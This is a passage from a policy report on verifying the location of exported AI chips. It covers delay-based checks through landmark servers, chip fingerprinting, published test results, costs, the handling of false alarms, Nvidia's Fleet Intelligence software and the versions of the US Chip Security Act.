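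In a test on 24 of Nvidia's H200 chips, the fingerprint from a single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and the better of two runs always did. But each run took about 2.9 seconds. Counting all of that as travel time to and from a landmark server would give a fibre radius of 290,000 km, which is too large to rule out any location on Earth.

The landmark server could subtract the usual computing time, as Tee and Happel envisage, but this would work only if that time hardly varied. An uncertainty of 10 ms, about a third of a percent of a 2.9-second run, would still add 1,000 km to the radius. An owner who found a way to run the program faster than expected could also use the time saved to hide a greater distance.

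A full attestation report isn't well suited to timing either. In the attestation service that Intel (2026) describes for Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips, the check goes through a remote Nvidia service, so timing the whole check would include the time spent contacting that service. It makes more sense to confirm the chip's identity first and then time a much shorter exchange.

Most AI chips can't run the whole procedure themselves, so the server's ordinary processor has to communicate with the landmark servers. If that processor alone answered the short timed messages, the result would show only where the processor was. Under the memo's proposal, the processor would therefore only pass on messages that the AI chip had signed, but this adds the signing time back into the measurement. Nvidia could fairly easily establish how long signing takes by timing a few thousand short signatures on each chip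 model and publishing the slowest and fastest results.

### What the tests have shown

Brass and Aarne tried the method on real ping times between data centres, supplied by the company WonderNetwork, though not on actual AI chips. They imagined a Japanese company that has a chip in Tokyo, with the nearest landmark server in Osaka. The average one-way time between the two cities was 4.665 ms, which gives a fibre radius of 933 km and makes China implausible. (North Korea was still theoretically possible, but they thought a chip there was very unlikely to have such a fast connection.)

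If the company secretly resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time to Osaka would rise to 24.24 ms and the radius to 4,848 km. The chip could then be in China, and the slow reply would give an agency a reason to investigate.

Both radii are much larger than the true distances. Tokyo is about 400 km from Osaka, and Shanghai is about 1,360 km from it, so the method overstated the distances by factors of roughly 2.3 and 3.6. This happens because internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route and every router on the way adds delay. In one of Brass and Aarne's examples, a packet from Moscow to New York went through Munich and Helsinki and covered 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km.

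If the verifier in the Tokyo example assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the radius grows from 933 km to about 1,400 km, slightly more than the distance from Osaka to Shanghai. The verifier then couldn't rule out Shanghai as the location of a chip that is really in Tokyo.

Brass and Aarne warn that such failed confirmations could be common at the vacuum limit, perhaps occurring in more than half of cases. This is a rough guess based on a moderate amount of experimenting with real ping times, and they don't give a count. They also used average times. A system that kept the shortest times would do better, though this might not help where routes are very indirect. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, long enough for the circle to cover the entire Earth. That was longer than the average between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine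 times as far away.

Kohls and Diaz ran a much larger test to estimate each computer's most likely position, rather than the farthest away it could be. In their system, VerLoc, the computers in a network time messages between themselves, without any trusted landmark servers. VerLoc converts these times into distances using the speeds of real internet traffic, which earlier studies found to range from 22 to 67 percent of the speed of light in a vacuum.

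VerLoc was first tested in a simulation of 1,000 computers across 15 European countries, each of which exchanged messages with about 80 or more others. The median error was 103 km, and VerLoc located computers in the right country 92 percent of the time. In a live test on Nym, a privacy network with thousands of computers, the median error was 60 km. Using 80 computers instead of 40 to measure each position changed that error by less than half a kilometre.

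These are good results for ordinary internet connections, but country-level accuracy of 92 percent would cause difficulties for export control. If an agency checked 10,000 honestly registered chips in Europe, about 800 would appear to be in the wrong country. Most of these errors would involve small neighbouring countries, such as Belgium and the Netherlands, and wouldn't matter to an agency that only wanted to rule out China. The tests also provide little evidence about accuracy in countries with worse networks than Europe's.

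The most precise result for an AI server comes from June 2026. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, rented a server with one of Nvidia's B200 chips and timed its replies to probes from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices around the world. They got results from 169 probes and discarded one because the reply to it was impossibly fast for its registered location. Measurements from the other 168 placed the server within 44 km of the data centre where the provider said it was, and ruled out all 11 false locations tested.

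The nearest probe got a reply in 0.79 ms, so the server was at most 79 km away. The 44 km figure comes from finding the position that best fits the timings from all the probes. No independent party confirmed where the server was, so the test shows only that the provider's claim was consistent with the timings.

Results were worse where probes were further away. An older V100 chip had 167 usable probes, nearly as many as the B200, but they placed it only within 270 km of its declared site, because the nearest probe could only show that the chip was within 298 km of it. In another test, Alpay and Alpay used just 30 landmark servers to locate a server in Sofia. The tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out New York and Singapore but not Reykjavik.

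A more serious limitation for locating chips is that the probes in the B200 test timed a reply from an open network port on the host machine, which the chip didn't sign. Alpay and Alpay measured the chip's fingerprint separately and stored both results in one certificate. Their test is strong evidence about how precisely probes can locate a server, but it doesn't show that a signed reply from the chip would be as fast.

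Avellar and Grunewald report that a "rudimentary version" of delay-based verification has already worked on Nvidia's H100 chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says that a demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial hosting service. Neither source gives a figure for the demonstration's precision. Nvidia has since built its own software on the same principle, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. A convincing test would time signed replies from chips at independently confirmed sites, including some near the border of a restricted country.

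Until someone publishes one, claims of a fixed precision deserve some caution. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, says that a software update could locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). A landmark server could guarantee that over fibre only if the chip's reply arrived within 0.8 ms. The B200's reply to its nearest probe just met that limit, but the V100's took much longer.

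### Where to put the landmark servers

The distance from a landmark server to the nearest restricted territory determines how fast a chip has to reply. These are the cut-offs for some pairs of places, before allowing any time for computing:

| Landmark server | Place to rule out | Distance | Longest round trip, fibre | Longest round trip, vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17.3 ms |
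| Singapore | Hainan | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13.3 ms |
| Osaka | Shanghai | 1,360 km | 13.6 ms | 9.1 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Gdansk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |

A chip in Singapore can reply with some delay and still pass, but one in Gdansk has to reply within a millisecond. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) cites earlier research in which the last stretch of network before a computer added the equivalent of about 5 ms of delay. If the full delay were added to the round-trip time, it would widen the fibre radius by 500 km and make the Gdansk check impossible. The B200 result shows that the delay can be much lower in a data centre, but an agency can't count on that at every site.

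Brass and Aarne would therefore spread landmark servers unevenly. They think North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are far from China and Russia, would need only several each. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, they would give each major city or small region its own. They estimate that the whole world would need several dozen at most.

That estimate is for ruling out restricted countries, and confirming that a chip is still in the right permitted country is often harder. Moving a chip 30 km from Singapore to Johor, just across the Malaysian border, would add only 0.3 ms to its round-trip time. To tell the two locations apart, a verifier would need landmark servers very close to the data centres, and the chip's signing time would have to vary by much less than 0.3 ms.

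If all the landmark servers are on one side of a chip, their circles overlap in a long area that may stretch across a border. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* deals with this by choosing three verifiers that surround the claimed site. The memo also recommends data centres with direct connections to the internet providers that chip owners use, because the private networks of large companies can add delay. An agency that rented its landmark servers from a cloud company, as the H100 demonstration did, would need to check how the traffic reached them.

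Once installed, the landmark servers can time messages to one another. Their locations are known, so the verifier can use the timings to learn how delay relates to distance on the local network. The memo proposes drawing a curve that about 95 percent of these measurements fall under, and using it to convert each delay into a maximum distance. This gives smaller circles than assuming a perfect fibre connection would, but about one measurement in 20 would produce a circle too small to include the chip's true position. The verifier also has to repeat the calibration as networks change.

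A landmark server could be in the same data centre as the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that measurements can be very precise at short range, and suggests that a well-protected chip could itself act as the landmark for others. It also describes a more private method where the chip takes the measurement and reports only that it is in a permitted area. The verifier would then depend on the chip's clock and protected hardware, and most proposals for existing chips avoid this dependence.

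### What it would cost

Published cost estimates seem to disagree. Brass and Aarne estimate that setting up a system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald give under $1 million for developing the chip software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers, and credit those figures to Brass and Aarne.

Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, which matches the higher range. The 2024 report, which calls its calculations "extremely tentative", assumes several dozen servers, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those prices, 40 servers would cost $300,000 to $900,000 over three years.

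The two estimates therefore differ in both the number of servers and the price of each. A few dozen servers might be enough to show that most chips aren't in China, while hundreds would be more useful for telling neighbouring countries apart. The memo cites a US study that used 450 landmark servers to get a precision of about 100 km. The higher price per server may be more realistic for machines that need good physical security, though neither source gives enough detail to tell.

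Even $12.5 million a year is small compared with the price of the hardware. It would buy only about 44 H100 servers at the price Greg Lui allegedly paid, $281,000 each. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, expect honest owners to benefit too, because they could show cheaply that they still had their chips. But owners would have to do some work, such as letting the landmark servers' messages through their firewalls.

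Neither estimate includes the cost of staff to follow up failed confirmations, which could easily become the largest expense. If an agency checked a million chips and couldn't confirm the location of 1 percent, it would have to ask about 10,000 chips. Many would be in the same buildings, so fewer inquiries would be needed, but they could still be a heavy load for BIS's small enforcement staff.

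## When a location result can be trusted

An agency that can't confirm where 10,000 chips are needs to know what each failed check means. A timed check can produce a fast valid reply, a slow valid reply or no reply. A reply is valid if its signature matches the chip's device key, and fast if it arrives within a cut-off the verifier set in advance. For example, a reply that reaches a verifier in Singapore within 20 milliseconds (ms) rules out mainland China, assuming the signal travels over fibre.

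### A fast reply

If a valid reply arrives before the cut-off, a chip with the right key was running within the calculated distance when it answered. An agency that only wants to know whether the chip is in China can then conclude that it isn't, but the reply doesn't confirm the chip's address.

The result also goes out of date. A chip can be in another country the day after it replies, and an agency that checks monthly might not notice for four weeks. The agency should record the date of each reply, the cut-off and the landmark server used, and decide how long a result stays valid. It should also keep the chip in the pool for random physical checks.

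A fast reply can mislead an agency even if nobody is cheating. In the B200 study, Alpay and Alpay discarded an impossibly fast reply, which they attributed to a probe registered at the wrong place. A verifier relying on that probe alone would have drawn its circle around the wrong spot, which is a good reason to want fast replies from at least two landmark servers.

### A slow reply

A slow valid reply shows that a chip with the right key is still running, but not where it is. The owner may have added the delay deliberately, or it may come from congestion, a roundabout route, slow signing or a distant landmark server.

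If a chip replies slowly, the easiest check is to measure again at another time of day and from another landmark server. If the reply is still slow, the verifier can compare the chip with others in the same building, which share most of their route to the landmark server. If most of them answer in about 5 ms and 64 take 35 ms, general congestion is unlikely to explain the delay. The verifier can also check the chip's past reply times. Brass and Aarne of IAPS suggest that a sudden change may mean that somebody has moved the chip. It may also mean that the data centre has changed its internet connection, but then the other chips in the building should show the same change.

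Some slow replies will remain unexplained. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators treat a chip as if it were in a restricted location whenever the measurements can't rule that out. Owners would then gain nothing by adding delay. But if Brass and Aarne are right that more than half of confirmations could fail at the vacuum limit, a regulator that fined owners or disabled chips over slow replies would punish many honest companies. Asking for a video walkthrough or a random return would do much less harm.

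### No reply

If a chip doesn't respond, the verifier learns nothing about where it is. The chip may have failed, or it may be switched off, in a storeroom or behind a new firewall. At the replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, the owners of 100,000 chips would replace about nine a week, so it is normal for a few scattered chips not to respond. If eight servers from the same delivery stop responding on the same day, the verifier should ask why, although a power fault could be responsible.

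The verifier should first check its own equipment. If chips belonging to several unrelated owners stop answering one landmark server, the server is probably at fault or under attack. Otherwise, the verifier should ask the owner for evidence, such as the maker's record of a returned board, and arrange an inspection if the owner has none.

Not answering is also the easiest option for anyone holding a diverted chip, because it takes no technical skill. That person may be beyond the agency's reach, so the registered owner has to be responsible for explaining why the chip didn't answer. The agency can set a deadline, after which it lists the chip as unverified and follows up. Without one, a smuggler would have little reason to fake a reply.

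### What a fast reply takes for granted

A fast reply is evidence of a chip's location only if the device key is still in that chip, the landmark server is trustworthy, the clock is reliable, and the assumed limit on signal speed is correct.

The security of the device key matters most. If someone extracts the key from a chip, another device near the landmark server can answer in its place, and the timing will look normal. The verifier would then record that device's location as the chip's. Each chip has its own key, so one stolen key compromises only that chip's results, but a design flaw that exposed the keys of a whole model would cast doubt on every fast reply from that model. This kind of identification relies on a security feature, Nvidia's confidential computing. Tee and Happel point out that Nvidia didn't design it to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip.

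A dishonest landmark server can report false times. In research that Brass and Aarne cite, an adversary who controlled a third of the servers could shift a location estimate by about 700 km. The damage could be worse in a simple test for whether a chip is outside China. If the verifier accepts one fast reply from any server, a single compromised server can make every chip it claims to have timed pass the test. Requiring agreement between servers makes this kind of cheating harder, and some methods, such as BFT-PoLoc, tolerate a limited share of dishonest servers. Servers inside a restricted country would give more precise results there, but that country's government could take them over more easily.

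Ordinary clock errors hardly matter, because the landmark server only has to time an interval of a few milliseconds. A clock that gained or lost five seconds a day would change the distance calculated from a 10 ms reply by about 60 metres. Tampering is the main danger, since a clock altered to show half the true time would halve the calculated distance. The chip's own clock matters only if the chip has to enforce a rule itself, such as shutting down after a month without confirming its location.

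Assuming a lower maximum signal speed makes location checks more convenient but less secure. If local internet traffic typically covers distance at 40 percent of the speed of light in a vacuum, using that speed for a 10 ms reply gives a radius of 600 km, compared with 1,000 km at the fibre limit. But a chip with a more direct connection than ordinary traffic may be outside the 600 km circle, and the verifier could wrongly clear it. Using the speed of light in a vacuum rules out this mistake, but more chips in permitted locations will fail the check. Brass and Aarne found no published calculations of how far an unusually fast connection could shift a result, so it is hard to say how much safety margin a verifier needs.

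The verifier also has to distinguish a chip's maximum distance from its most likely position. Extra delay can only enlarge the circle that marks the maximum distance, but it can move a best-fit position, which a verifier calculates by weighing many delays together. Brass and Aarne cite an experiment in which added delay moved such an estimate by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 percent chance of avoiding detection. A figure for typical accuracy, such as VerLoc's 60 km, therefore doesn't describe how accurate the estimate is when an owner is trying to deceive the verifier.

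### Recognising a chip without its key

Tee and Happel's manufacturing fingerprints would remove the dependence on device keys. The manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprint before sale, and a trusted server would later request it. Each request includes a number, called a seed, that changes the fingerprint, so an owner can't reuse an old response.

The test used 24 H200 chips, with ten runs on each chip for each of two seeds, or 480 runs in total. Eight of the ten runs served as the recorded fingerprint and the other two as the later check. Single runs were 98.8 percent accurate (95 percent confidence interval 97.3 to 99.5 percent), and paired runs were 100 percent accurate (95 percent confidence interval 98.5 to 100 percent). In a separate test on eight chips with 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

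These results are promising, but the runs all came from the same 24 chips, so the intervals reveal little about how the method would work on thousands of others. Even an error rate of 1.5 percent, which the results for paired runs don't exclude, would mean 1,500 mistakes among 100,000 chips. The test also picked the closest match among the 24 chips, so it would return a match even for a chip that wasn't one of them. A verifier checking for a substitute would have to decide whether the match was close enough, and Tee and Happel don't report an error rate for that decision.

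They also don't know whether fingerprints survive shipping, restarts and changes in temperature. Somewhat encouragingly, Alpay and Alpay found that a different kind of fingerprint on one of Nvidia's consumer chips barely changed during six hours at full load, but six hours is short compared with a chip's working life. Their main comparison was also between two chips of different models, which are easier to tell apart than two of the same model.

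Security is the largest gap. The method works only if nobody can predict a chip's fingerprint or produce it quickly without the chip, and Tee and Happel say that testing this would take repeated attempts to break the system. With eight runs of 2.9 seconds per seed, recording enough fingerprints for a weekly check over five years would also occupy each chip for about an hour and 40 minutes before sale. That might be acceptable for such an expensive product, but the millions of chips already sold could be covered only if someone first confirmed which chip is which.

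Physicists are working on a way to prove a location without relying on a secret key. Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices*, used entangled particles, whose measurements are linked in ways that ordinary signals can't reproduce. They placed two verifiers 195 metres apart and ran the procedure 335 times over two days. Measured along the line between the verifiers, the region to which they confined the responding device was about 2.5 times shorter than the best non-quantum method could achieve. The security proof holds only if the adversaries have no more than a tiny amount of entanglement before each trial. The method is still laboratory work, because the device being located needs quantum equipment that AI chips don't have.

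### Matching the protection to the adversary

How much a verifier should worry about these weaknesses depends on who has the chip. Brass and Aarne use three classes of adversary, taken from earlier work by Aarne, Fist and Withers:

| Class | Behaviour | Protection needed | Suitable setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Spends little on cheating and badly wants to avoid being caught | Basic security | Domestic regulation |
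| Covertly adversarial | Will spend a lot, but still wants to avoid being caught | Exceptionally secure software or hardware | Export controls on large international companies |
| Openly adversarial | Will spend a great deal and doesn't mind being caught | Provably secure software or hardware | Harder export-control cases and treaties |

Brass and Aarne use US technology companies as their example of the minimally adversarial class, because these companies have little to gain from cheating and a lot to lose. Even satellite positioning might be good enough for checking their chips if it worked indoors. For these owners, a delay-based check on existing chips is mainly a cheap way to find honest mistakes in the registry.

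If the allegations are true, the defendants in the Super Micro case belong in the covert class, because they staged thousands of replicas to avoid being caught. Against people like this, the verifier needs well-protected keys, several landmark servers near each site and occasional attestation over a direct connection. Registering each chip at a specific site also helps. If a chip registered in Canada were moved to South Africa, it would be very hard to pass off as still being in Canada, so a smuggler would have to obtain chips registered close to their real destination.

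An openly adversarial government can take a chip apart, and no AI chip on sale is known to be provably secure against this. Brass and Aarne still see some value in checking, because cheating costs money and people make mistakes. But a fast reply from a chip shouldn't replace an inspection when a state physically controls the chips and has a strong motive to deceive.

Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based verification "high" for effectiveness, the same as on-site inspection, though they accept that adversaries can evade it. That rating is hard to reconcile with Brass and Aarne's view that motivated and sophisticated adversaries could probably get around the checks, or with the limits of Nvidia's key protection. "Medium" seems fairer for today's chips. The rating could rise if independent experts with physical access tried to defeat the system and failed.

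### Gaps that need no attacker

Delay-based verification needs a running chip, so it can't detect diversion between export and installation. The registry can at least include a date by which each chip should first reply. If installation takes the four to five months that Jensen Huang describes, a smuggler's chips could look identical to an honest buyer's for that long. Random return requests are useful during this period because an owner can ship a boxed chip as easily as an installed one.

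Some data centres deliberately keep their computers off the internet, which O'Gara and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. An agency could put a landmark server inside the isolated network and collect its records during visits, but the chip owner would control the building, which weakens the assumption that nobody has tampered with the server. For a small number of secret or sensitive sites, ordinary inspections may be simpler.

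Older chips are a larger gap. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is available for Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Hopper includes the H100 and H200, the chips in Operation Gatekeeper. The omission doesn't seem to be due to a basic hardware limit, because Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the same attestation steps for Hopper and Blackwell. However, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, citing Reuters, reports that Blackwell has more advanced verification features than Hopper or the older Ampere generation. Until Nvidia adds attestation for Hopper, a location reading from an H100 in Fleet Intelligence won't prove which chip it came from. A registry should therefore record whether each result came with attestation.

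Finally, timing can't distinguish between places that are too close together on opposite sides of a border. Central Hong Kong and central Shenzhen are about 30 km apart, as are Singapore and Johor. Even the 79 km circle from the B200 study, drawn around a landmark server in Hong Kong, would cover most of Shenzhen. US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so BIS doesn't need to tell the two cities apart, but anyone whose rules differ across that border would need to. Galileo antennas or similar satellite services might help, though O'Gara and colleagues note that owners might also need a secure clock near the chips. Otherwise, the verifier can record only that the chip is in one of the two places, and send someone to check which one if the difference matters.

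### How many alarms are false

Even a fairly accurate location check produces mostly false alarms when few chips have been diverted. For example, if 500 of 100,000 chips (0.5 percent) have been diverted, a check might flag all 500 along with 2 percent of the other 99,500. The agency would then have 2,490 alarms to investigate, and 1,990 of them, or about 80 percent, would be false.

Like the warning signs among buyers, an alarm is useful without being proof, since it raises the chance that a chip is diverted from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 5. The false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest chips that trigger an alarm, makes an enormous difference:

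| False-alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 100 | 500 | 83% |
| 2% | 1,990 | 500 | 20% |
| 50% | 49,750 | 500 | 1% |

The bottom row is roughly what an agency could expect if it used the vacuum limit and treated every failed confirmation as an alarm, and if Brass and Aarne's guess proved right. The example also makes the generous assumption that the check catches every diverted chip. If it caught only half of them at the 2 percent rate, 11 percent of the alarms would be true, and 250 diverted chips would pass.

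If the agency immediately retests the 2,490 chips and the false alarms are independent, only about 40 false alarms will remain, and 93 percent of all remaining alarms will be true. In practice, a chip with a bad connection will often fail again for the same reason, so a different kind of check is more useful than a third or fourth measurement. If the agency instead checks every chip monthly and investigates each first failure, about 21,000 chips will trigger at least one false alarm in a year, assuming independence.

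Grouping the alarms reduces the work. At eight chips per server, 2,490 alarms could come from as few as 312 servers, and a single faulty connection could cause hundreds of the alarms. The agency can start with the sites where the alarms don't fit a network fault, such as a building where only the chips from one reseller have stopped responding.

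## Location checks in use and in law

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring chips and reporting their locations. Congress may soon require some form of check on every exported AI chip, although the latest public text of the bill would also accept methods that don't involve software.

### What Fleet Intelligence does

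Fleet Intelligence is mainly a maintenance tool. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server, and the agent sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. According to Nvidia's release post, the readings include power use, temperature, hardware errors and the links between chips. The operator sees the results on a dashboard, either for its whole fleet or for one "compute zone", a group of servers in the same place. Nvidia doesn't charge for the service.

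The agent is read-only, so it can't change a server's settings. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, and customers can save a sample of its output to see what it sends. It collects data about machines, so it shouldn't reveal who is renting a chip.

On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the service also runs attestation daily or on request. The agent collects signed measurements from each chip and sends them to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares them with the values Nvidia expects and returns a pass or a fail. The service monitors Hopper chips but does not run attestation on them.

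In December 2025, an Nvidia official said that the software would work out locations from communication delays with Nvidia-run servers, TRT World reported. This is delay-based verification, with those servers as the landmarks. Nvidia's release post doesn't explain the method, and Nvidia hasn't disclosed whether the chip itself signs the timed replies. If it doesn't, the operator could alter the agent or forward its messages. The operator may also enter part of the location shown on the dashboard, since the post describes a zone as servers "enrolled in the same physical or cloud location".

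It's also unclear who sees the location. Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the early version let Nvidia see chips appearing in forbidden regions. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer. Nvidia's November statement, quoted in Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*, describes a tool that lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". This suggests the customer shows the results to BIS. If so, BIS should get the results directly from Nvidia's service, because a customer could edit a downloaded report or leave out a building.

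### From an optional tool to a requirement

Nvidia first presented the software in December 2025 as optional for customers. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia hadn't yet formally confirmed that the software could locate a chip. Jacobs thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling, since operators could decline to use it. The cloud companies Lambda and IREN were among the early testers, and Nvidia made the software generally available in May 2026.

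In autumn 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, so companies have a good reason to enrol. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia didn't clarify whether existing partners also had to enrol or whether it would extend the condition to other regions.

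The November announcement went further by covering neoclouds everywhere outside the United States. Nvidia made it the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions from House committees about diverted chips. Nvidia also created the post of chief compliance officer, and the officer will report to both Huang and the board, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Reporting to the board could matter, because colleagues of Super Micro's compliance staff allegedly got around them.

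Several things that an auditor would need to know are still undisclosed:

- When the requirement starts. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no timetable.
- What happens to a neocloud that refuses. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* found no enforcement procedures or penalties.
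- How accurate the locations are, and how Nvidia or BIS would verify them during an audit.
- Whether neoclouds must enrol the chips they already own or only new purchases.
- How soon after delivery a chip must first report.

If Nvidia sets no date for the first report, a smuggler can keep ordering servers while claiming that earlier ones are in storage, where no agent could report from them. The buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly made this claim.

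Nvidia's main means of enforcement is presumably to stop selling to a company or end its partner status. That should deter a neocloud that wants the next generation of chips, but not one that can buy from resellers, as Megaspeed seems to have done after Nvidia put it on its no-sell list. According to The Korea Times, Huang told the Senate that the smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer". A buyer that far down the chain may have no agreement with Nvidia.

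### How many chips it covers

Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. A spokesperson has said that "tens of millions of GPUs" are in service in approved countries. If that means at least 20 million, the software covers about 0.5 percent of them.

However, the two figures may count different sets of chips. The larger one could include chips that aren't used in data centres, and it probably includes many that belong to the big American cloud companies, which the new requirement doesn't affect. The percentage covered should be calculated from the number of chips that neoclouds hold outside the United States. Nvidia hasn't given that number, so nobody else can do the calculation, as Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* notes.

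Even without knowing the total, the 100,000 chips that the software monitors look like a small number. According to customs records, Megaspeed alone imported 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, so enrolling that one neocloud could have more than doubled the number of chips monitored. US officials think more than 115,000 chips have reached China illegally, about as many as the software monitors.

The chips that customers enrolled voluntarily also aren't a random sample. A company with diverted chips had good reason not to enrol, so a low rate of problems among the first 100,000 chips would be weak evidence about the rest. The requirement should reduce this bias, but only if Nvidia compares each neocloud's enrolled chips with its purchases. Otherwise a company that bought 2,000 chips could enrol the 1,500 it still has and pass every check.

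### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would give the US government the power to require checks like these, whichever company made the chip. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in 2025. The bill has since changed substantially, mostly to give the Commerce Department more time and companies more ways to comply.

| | Bill as introduced, 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Defence-bill amendment, June 2026 |
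|---|---|---|---|
| What must be verified | The chip's location | That chips haven't gone to unauthorised regions | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern |
| Methods that count | Location verification | Location verification | On-site audits or inventories, company certificates, delay-based checks and others |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days after enactment | Not in the committee's summary | One year after enactment |
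| Duty to report | Holders of export authorisations report credible signs of diversion or tampering | Chipmakers report credible signs of diversion | Commerce may require reports of failed checks |
| Disabling chips | Commerce studies ways to modify chips acquired illegally | Commerce studies further safeguards | No instruction to require kill switches or geofencing |

The original U.S. House bill would have required companies to equip each covered chip with location verification before exporting it. The Commerce Department could have accepted software, firmware, hardware or a physical mechanism, as long as it was feasible when the bill became law. Physical audits alone would hardly have met the requirement, because inspectors visit after export and their visits aren't part of the chip. A House draft from July 2025 already allowed audits and company certificates instead.

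The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, the same month that prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays a congressional press release that describes three main provisions: location verification, chipmakers' reports of diversion, and a study of further safeguards. These broadly follow the original bill, though the summary does not mention audits or certificates.

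The most detailed version, from June, is Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which would add the measure to the annual defence bill. The amendment would require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip to a destination of concern, which is easier than confirming the chip's exact location.

Three of the accepted methods are:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
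- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable;
- delay-based checks using a trusted landmark server.

The "attestations" in the amendment are company promises rather than signed replies from chips. As in the July 2025 draft, a US company that relies on an attestation must show that it continuously controls its chips. A large US cloud company could therefore comply without location technology, so the law wouldn't create a technical location record for every exported chip. Commerce could require stricter methods for certain regions or companies.

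Before the requirement takes effect, the June version also requires Commerce to report to Congress on suitable mechanisms within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. If the president signed that text on 31 December 2026, the report would be due in late July 2027 and the proposed regulations in late September, leaving about three months for public comments and the final rule. The original deadline would have fallen at the end of June 2027.

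#### Reports and records

The 2025 bill would have required a company with an export authorisation to tell BIS promptly if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The June version would instead let Commerce decide whether to require reports when checks fail. Companies would first get a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism.

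The extra time would help BIS because a retest can clear many false alarms before anyone reports them. But a smuggler could also use that time to invent an explanation, so the final rule would need to specify the number of days.

Both versions would also allow, but not require, a government registry of exported chips. The registry would be easier to compile under the June version, which would let Commerce demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing a chip. The 2025 bill would let Commerce demand information only from holders of licences or other authorisations.

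#### Chips the law would miss

The requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip already installed in Malaysia, for example, would need no mechanism until it changed hands or left the country. The proposal wouldn't cover most chips already abroad at first, and secret resales wouldn't bring them into the system, because smugglers wouldn't comply.

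Chips in the United States are also exempt under the June version. In Operation Gatekeeper, the buyers allegedly told sellers that many of the chips were for American customers. Someone who used the same trick under the new law could obtain a chip that nobody was checking, then export it under a false description.

Officials may not read the June version as directing Commerce to require a kill switch, which could shut a chip down remotely; geofencing, which could stop a chip working outside a permitted area; or hardware changes for location verification. These clauses do not ban such mechanisms, but they are a clear change from the 2025 bill, which told Commerce to study ways to modify the functionality of illegally acquired chips and allowed it to require additional mechanisms later.

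### The bill's status in December 2026

The Chip Security Act hadn't become law by early December 2026. The House had passed a defence bill without comparable provisions, but the Senate's November version included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The administration had discussed the export-control measures with lawmakers but hadn't endorsed them.

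Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the Act's inclusion in the final defence bill on 3 December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that he was the last leader whose agreement the Act needed. These people expected the text within days and said that negotiators had made few changes. Both chambers then had to pass the bill, and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for at least half a century, so the Act's chances look good.

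The final text is not yet public, so people outside the talks can't be sure which deadlines and methods it contains. Eastland describes a requirement for either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which is closer to the June version than to the original bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren described the aim as having every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". If the final text keeps the June definition, her description overstates the requirement, because a company could comply through regular audits without tagging its chips.

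### The rule on remote access

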